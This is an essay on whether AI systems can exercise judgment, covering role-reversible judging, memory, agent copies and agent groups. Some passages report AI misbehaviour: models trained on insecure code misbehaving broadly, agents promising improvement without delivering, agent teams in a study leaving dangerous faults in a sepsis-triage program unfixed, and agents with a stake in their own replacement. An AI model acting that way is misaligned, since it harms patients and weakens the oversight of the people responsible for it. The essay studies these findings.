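Some legal scholars would not let machines judge court cases even if they decided them better than people do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be on trial herself. They say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants.

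This argument concerns the right to judge, not the ability. A diplomat with immunity from prosecution could sit in the public gallery, follow the evidence carefully and correctly conclude that the defendant is guilty. She would have judged the case, but on this view her immunity should keep her off the jury.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, come closer to a claim about ability. They argue that people who can themselves be judged find it easier to show mercy, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the weaker claim that the merciful part of judgment will be "far harder to automate". Mercy, unlike justice, is undeserved, so legal rules can't fully explain it.

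A language model can recommend a lighter sentence than a defendant deserves. Whether that could count as mercy may again depend on whether the model has the right to grant it. A bank clerk who secretly deletes a customer's debt has not forgiven it, even if his motives were kind, because he had no right to forgive it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if role-reversibility is meant to discourage judges from being harsh to people unlike themselves, careful testing might guard against the same harshness in an AI judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, raises a separate objection about how machines decide. Even if an AI system accurately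 predicted what a good judge would do, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. This objection is weaker if a network can learn about the subject behind the patterns, as Othello-GPT learned to track the board from lists of moves.

The ideal of equality can also favour machines. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems can reduce the power that some people have over others, because governments no longer have to rely on officials' discretion. A woman claiming a benefit, for example, would not have to please the official handling her claim. The argument is most plausible for systems that apply fixed rules, since a model that used its own judgment would bring discretion back.

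Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), thinks that something is missing even when an AI system makes the correct decision. If a court sends a man to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that would save him, someone should appreciate what the decision means for him and take it on as their own. She doesn't think AI systems can do this, since they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. She adds that even if they could, we would still have to ask whether we ought to hand over responsibilities that we have to one another.

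### Thinking from where other people stand

A person's life can also bias their judgment. A landlord knows a great deal about rents, but he has a financial interest in them. Kant recommended in 1790 that people think from the standpoint of everyone else, and Hannah Arendt made this central to her account of political judgment. In one of her lectures, she imagined looking at a slum dwelling and considering how she would feel if she had to live there. She thought that the more standpoints she could imagine, the better her judgment would be, as long as she set aside her private interests. She wrote that Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, was unable to think from anyone else's standpoint, and she connected this with his habit of talking in clichés.

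Pamuk (2023) suggests in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* that a political conception of judgment, such as the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's, could help settle which tasks require judgment, a question Smith's account left open. On Arendt's conception, the obvious candidates are decisions that people in different positions will all have to live with.

Arendt described thinking from other standpoints as "being and thinking in my own identity where actually I am not". She distinguished this from "counting noses" and from trying to feel like somebody else. In her example, a visitor to a slum judges as herself, and she may be angrier than the people who live there if years of hopelessness have dulled their sense of outrage. Arendt's judge therefore needs a point of view of her own. A language model might seem well placed to judge the slum, because it has learned from the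 writings of landlords and tenants and neither pays nor collects rent, but a model that only averaged their opinions would be counting noses.

### A view from everywhere

In *Justice After Identity*, W. Russell Neuman considers whether a model might do more than that. He starts from John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice without knowing what their position in society will be. Neuman suggests that a model could approach the same impartiality by combining many identities instead of forgetting one. But as discussed in section 1, answers that sound impartial might only average the sources or reflect what training rewarded. Neuman adds that they might repeat the norms of educated, English-speaking institutions.

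To distinguish these explanations, he proposes giving a model the same policy questions under different conditions:

- Researchers give the model no identity.
- They tell it that it is rich or poor, or an employer or a worker.
- They tell it that it does not know which position it will occupy.
- They tell it that it has an equal chance of becoming each person.
- They replace familiar groups with invented ones, called Orins, Belans and Taves, and specify each group's size, income, health and exposure to risk.

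A small example shows why the wording matters. Suppose a society has 90 Orins and 10 Taves, and has to choose between two policies.

| | Welfare of each Orin | Welfare of each Tave | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 60 | 10 | 55 |
| Policy B | 50 | 30 | 48 |

Someone who has an equal chance of being any of the hundred people and wants the highest expected welfare should choose A, while someone who follows Rawls in giving priority to the worst off should choose B. Neuman wants to know whether a model's choices depend on what researchers tell it about its prospects or only on the word "fairness".

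The invented groups are the most useful part of the design, because nobody has written opinions about Taves for a model to average. Neuman also suggests reversing familiar positions, for example by making a historically dominant group the poorest. A model that reasons about who is disadvantaged should protect that group, while a model that has only learned which groups usually deserve sympathy might not. Comparing models before and after post-training would help show where any such tendency came from.

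In the paper's abstract, Neuman announces data comparing people with base models, which have had only pretraining, and with fine-tuned models. But in the paper itself, he presents these as comparisons that researchers should make. He concludes that researchers can use models to test this kind of impartiality, not that models have it.

Neuman thinks a model should ignore group labels when people's circumstances are the same, but take a history of exclusion into account when it affects their opportunities. A model that treated everyone identically would not meet this standard. Similarly, *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that a system has already taken a stance if it pays too little attention to identity when interpreting a social situation. For instance, whether a joke at an office party was cruel can depend on who told it about whom.

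Neuman doesn't think role-play can replace experience. A model that answers as a poor woman may choose the right words, and even match the average opinions of poor women in surveys, but it isn't at risk of eviction. He would take the simulation seriously only if it also reproduced the trade-offs these women make and the ways they disagree with one another. Even then, a government with a duty to consult them could not do so by asking the model, because the women themselves have a right to be heard.

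He also warns that models may seem impartial only because they have nothing to gain. An agent with a memory, long-term goals and a role in an organization could become another interested party, especially if someone asked it whether it should be replaced. Smith wanted a judge to be vulnerable to real threats, and Arendt wanted one without private interests in the matter. People can meet both requirements, even though the two appear to conflict. A magistrate has a family, friends and a mortgage, and she steps aside only when a case involves them. An agent that has managed a hospital's supplies for a year could likewise help decide which ward gets a new scanner, as long as someone else decides whether to renew the agent's contract.

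## Memory, copies and groups of agents: which systems could meet the requirements

Whether an agent has the history that judgment requires depends partly on what we count as the agent. An agent that has managed a hospital's supplies for a year has placed orders, argued with suppliers and learned which wards run out of gloves. But "the agent" could refer to several things with different pasts. It could be the model's weights, which were trained before the hospital used them and have not changed since. It could be this morning's session, which started at eight o'clock. Or it could be the notes, which go back a year but can't place orders by themselves.

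### What has the past?

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers tried to identify what a chatbot user is talking to. He rejected the model itself and the hardware, for reasons that Beckmann and Butlin set out in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). A model is an abstract function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. A particular computer does not qualify either, because a user's successive messages may go to machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine handles other people's conversations at the same time.

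Chalmers settled on the thread, a series of runs of a model in which each run receives the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him describing this link as roughly a "memory" relation. Chalmers credits threads only with quasi-beliefs, which a thing has if we can interpret its behaviour as showing belief. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some. So his account identifies threads as the candidates for making judgments but doesn't show that they make any.

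The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasts through the conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that successive steps share only a transcript and similar weights, which is too little to make them stages of one mind. They reply that the network also passes on its own intermediate results. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicts the word after the first 101 tokens, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). This reply is weaker than the number of links might lead one to think, because the same model could compute those results again from the transcript. But a different model would compute different results, which gives some reason to think that switching models in mid-conversation replaces one candidate mind with another. Chalmers's threads, by contrast, continue through such a switch.

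Another candidate is a lasting character, such as the "Claude" that many users feel they know. Researchers have found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider two further views, that a mind is a character within a single conversation or that it is the same character across all the conversations in which a model adopts it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that both views need these characters to be fairly distinct and stable inside the network. Congdon doubts that they are stable enough, since a user who tells a model to play a villain can reverse its apparent beliefs at once.

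These candidates suit different requirements. Selection happened to the weights. A promise to a supplier belongs to the thread in which the agent made it, and to later sessions that receive the notes about it. It doesn't belong to the character, which also appears in many conversations unrelated to the supplier. A reputation for accuracy may well belong to the character or the model. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes a similar point about the word "I", which in a model's output may refer to a model, a service, a character or a session. Anyone who infers a mental state from a sentence containing "I" has to specify which of these is supposed to be in that state.

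The most natural candidate for the hospital's agent is the model running with its notes and tools. This system combines a training history with a year of work, much as a nurse combines inherited reflexes with what she learned on the ward.

### A bare model or a whole hospital?

We could also draw the boundary more widely, to include the people who work with the agent. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* draws it narrowly. It lists seven differences between human and machine judgment:

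- People start from what they perceive, and models start from text.
- People make out objects and intentions in a situation, while models cut a string into tokens.
- People draw on memories of their own lives, and models on statistical associations.
- Emotions and goals guide people but not models.
- People reason about causes, and models rely on correlations.
- People can notice that they are unsure and withhold judgment, but models must always produce something.
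- People's judgments express what they value and have consequences for them.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, object that this compares a person who has a whole society's resources with a model stripped of its own. People also mistake correlations for causes and are overconfident. They do better when they have written records, instruments and colleagues who check their work. Cabitza and Colombo imagine two doctors who use the same language model. One simply asks it questions. The other uses a system that shows her the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, marks where the sources conflict and makes her sign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second arrangement is much more trustworthy.

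Cabitza and Colombo are right about the comparison, but their example doesn't support the claim that machines judge. In the second arrangement, the doctor checks the guideline and signs, so she does the judging. Cabitza and Colombo accept this and leave understanding and responsibility with people and institutions.

The list of seven looks less secure when we apply it to the hospital's agent. The bare model has no memories of its own past, but the agent has a dated record of a supplier sending the wrong syringes in March. The agent must always produce some output, but it can request a stock count and wait for the result before ordering. *Epistemological Fault Lines* calls memory and tools "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions", on the grounds that they leave the model itself unchanged. That is a good reason to deny that the model alone judges, but a poor reason to deny that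 the model together with its memory and tools does.

### Five systems

The following five systems differ in their pasts and in the company they keep:

- A chatbot with no memory or tools answers one nurse's questions about dressings.
- The agent has managed the hospital's supplies for a year and kept its notes.
- An exact copy of that agent starts work in a second hospital.
- A group of agents settle their own conventions, with no people taking part.
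- A robot starts with little knowledge and spends years growing up in a family. Nobody has built one.

| | Single chat | Agent after a year | Its copy | Group of agents | Raised robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with things | Only through what people wrote | Yes, through stock counts and deliveries | Inherited at first, then its own | Depends on whether their task involves things | Yes, through its own senses |
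| Selection | Yes, in training | Yes, in training and partly in which notes survive | The same as the original's | Yes, in training, and useful conventions may last | Yes, in its own learning |
| Shared rules | Partly: it uses ours, but corrections are soon lost | Yes, and corrections can last | Yes, if its new colleagues follow the same rules | Only if they can discover mistakes as well as mismatches | Yes, learned from people who correct it |
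| Answerability | Briefly: it can give reasons and retract | Largely, though others can edit its record | For claims it still makes, but promises need reassigning | Weak unless someone answers for the whole | Yes, growing as a child's does |
| Upbringing | No, unless post-training counts | An apprenticeship without a childhood | The results without the years | No, beyond what training supplied | Yes |
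| Care | Not shown | Not shown, though its aims last longer | As for the original | Not shown, since points in a game are not enough | Possible, but upbringing doesn't guarantee it |

### What a year of notes provides

In *What is agent memory?* (2026), Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, says he thinks memory is one of the biggest differences between people and language models. In people, he writes, "the model is the memory", because experience keeps changing the brain. The hospital's agent has fixed weights, so it is more like a capable person with amnesia who keeps a careful diary.

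A stored memory helps an agent only if the agent retrieves it when it is relevant. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes results from Continual-ARC, a benchmark that tests whether agents improve through experience. One system had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it chose six memory entries before it saw each task. When a puzzle recurred and the right rule was available, the six entries included it in only 40 of 154 cases.

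Old notes can also make an agent perform worse. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which the facts changed after agents had recorded them. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. Similarly, an agent that has noted fifty times that gloves arrive on Tuesdays may do worse than a newcomer once the supplier switches to Thursdays.

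Newer agents seem better at choosing what to keep. In an experiment that Lorica describes, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept ten, mostly plans and rules it had tested, and got much further. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and tidies its memories (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). This is closer to learning from practice than storing transcripts is. But *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that Romain Froger and colleagues found agents less reliable when they worked through a series of tasks without a reset, and that training them on such series helped.

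An agent can therefore work at the hospital for a year without learning from the experience. Lorica suggests comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks. If the hospital's agent orders no better than the copy without memory, it has learned nothing from its record.

Other people can also change this record. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can export an agent's memories, share them among agents, delete parts of them or restore an earlier version. A manager could delete the note of a promise, and the agent would then deny in good faith that it had made one. Human employees forget promises too, but their employers can't make them forget. A log shows which session each of the agent's memories came from, so a supplier who could see the log could prove that the agent had made the promise.

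### What a copy inherits

Suppose the hospital's owners open a second hospital and copy the agent, including its notes, overnight. The next morning, both agents have the note about the wrong syringes and check catalogue numbers before ordering.

The copy differs from Swampman, whose resemblance to Davidson was a coincidence. It checks catalogue numbers because of what happened in March, even though the lesson reached it through a file transfer. Arriving overnight did not reduce the copy's skill, just as it did not reduce Ana's skill as a nurse. The original's year of good orders gives the copy's new colleagues some evidence of that skill, and the evidence is strongest for similar work. If the new hospital has a burns unit and the old one didn't, the staff should watch what the copy orders for it.

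It is harder to say whether the copy itself sent the syringes back. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person continues wherever their memories and psychology continue. On Friday the original agent's memories and psychology continue in two agents, which can't both be the one that existed on Thursday, since they are now different from each other. But we can decide whether the copy has learned from the syringes without settling this.

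Commitments are more complicated, because a copy inherits the original agent's claims by continuing to hold them but inherits a promise only if someone assigns it. Suppose the original said on Wednesday that a batch of dressings was sterile, and on Friday both agents still say so. If a laboratory finds bacteria in the batch, both should take the claim back. But if the original also promised to pay a supplier £4,000 by Monday and both agents keep that promise, the supplier gets £8,000. Someone has to decide which agent will pay, just as a firm decides who will take over a departing manager's contracts.

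Blame divides in a similar way. Suppose the original ordered expired dressings on Wednesday because it never checked dates. Both agents now have this habit, so both should be corrected. But there was only one bad order, so fining each agent for the full loss would charge for it twice. If the original makes a new mistake next month, the copy isn't to blame, though the copy's staff should check whether it is about to do the same.

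Copying also makes it easier to escape a penalty. If the nurses stop trusting the agent, a manager could start a copy from last month's notes under a new name, as a disreputable builder might close his company and open another. Losing standing can improve an agent's conduct only if any copy with the same bad habit loses standing too.

### Agents that settle their own conventions

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) tested whether groups of language models could agree on a name without anyone in charge. In each round, two of 24 agents, paired at random, each chose one of ten letters as the name. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds but didn't know it belonged to a group.

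Groups of agents reached agreement whichever of the four models they ran on, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds of play across the group. The groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have at the start. When there were only two letters, agents with no memory chose between them about equally, yet the groups settled on one far more often than the other. Agents that always used the other letter could convert everyone else if they made up enough of the group, which was 2% with one model and 67% with another.

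This is a convention, but probably no agent ever treated another as mistaken. In the data Ashery and colleagues analyse most closely, an agent whose letter did not match its partner's switched to the partner's letter 97.3% of the time. That is more like two people stepping aside for each other in a corridor than like the grandmother telling the girl that the white thing is a bag. No letter was correct before the group chose it, so the group as a whole had nothing to be wrong about.

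*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) proposes a less demanding test that doesn't depend on what agents think. A regularity is a norm if members' reactions to one another keep it going, if they act as though something is at stake for them, and if a similar group could have settled on something else. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the letter game passes, but note that the experimenters supplied the stake by awarding points. A follow-up by Flint and colleagues suggests that it doesn't always pass. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, every group that agreed chose the same word. The outcome then depends on preferences from training, which the agents' interactions amplify, and the group has no real alternative.

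Even a norm enforced by penalties requires very little judgment. Anagnou and Salge describe simple pricing programs that learned to keep prices high and, when one program undercut the others, to punish it with a temporary price war. Each program responded to the others' penalties, but none could say what was wrong with a low price or consider whether high prices were fair.

Evidence from larger groups is mixed. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with about 2.6 million members. The agents interacted constantly, but their posts hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on the same network for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others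 broke them. But an agent can object to a post without changing what its author does next. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologize and promise to improve but then fail to, and recommend measuring what agents do.

### Can they correct one another?

On the weaker view of rule-following, a group of agents that ran a warehouse could have a practice of its own, because its members could discover their mistakes. If a blue label meant "urgent" and an agent put one on a crate of spare mops, the others could see from the delivery dates that the label was wrong.

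However, copies are poor at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose two agents each misread one invoice in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same invoice only one time in a hundred. If they are exact copies with the same evidence, they may misread all the same invoices, in which case checking one against the other achieves nothing. Agents built on different models, or with access to different evidence, would make a better society than many copies with the same evidence.

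Adding more agents can also weaken responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases required treating 27 out of 100 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 each. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how to weigh lives against money.

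With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agents' programs, by about 59 percentage points. Team members were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to fix a dangerous fault when they found one, often because it lay outside their part of the work. Across the models, the single agents' advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

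Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down what safety required. This suggests that the agents could notice and fix the danger, but that the presence of possible critics didn't make any of them take responsibility for the result. The same is often true of people, such as witnesses to an accident who may each assume that someone else has called an ambulance.

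The study covers only Claude models, and its results varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than its single agents, and responsibility explained the gap less clearly. A lower safety score may also partly reflect a decision to give more weight to cost.

A well-organized group of agents could therefore correct its members and hold them to account. That might be enough for judgments about their warehouse. If they ran the hospital's supplies, though, a patient who went without a dressing would also need to be able to ask someone for an explanation, and agents that answered only to one another would have no reason to give her one.

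### A robot raised among people

Shanahan (2024) observes that people learn language by interacting physically with other speakers in a world they share, whereas a language model has no body. A robot that grew up in a family could learn as people do, for example by handling cups and hearing its family talk about them to learn the word "cup". By age fifteen, it would have had the contact with speakers and a shared world that Davidson wanted, as well as the childhood that Collins thinks models lack.

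The robot's designers would still have to give it something that made the family's reactions matter to it. Anagnou and Salge note that a treat can teach a dog to sit because the dog already wants food, whereas developers supply the goal when they reward a language model. A childhood therefore isn't enough, though this doesn't show that the robot couldn't care, since children don't choose to want food or company either. The robot might spend fifteen years learning when to look sorry, so the family would have to find out whether it also took more care with the cups when nobody was watching.

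Suppose the family becomes convinced that the robot judges as well as any fifteen-year-old, and the manufacturer makes a thousand exact copies overnight. Each copy can tell a cracked cup from a sound one and explain why the difference matters. As in Ana's case, the years of practice seem to be the cause of the judgment, not part of what judging is. The family's relationship with the robot is harder to copy, because all thousand copies remember promising to visit the grandmother on Sunday, but she expects only one visitor.
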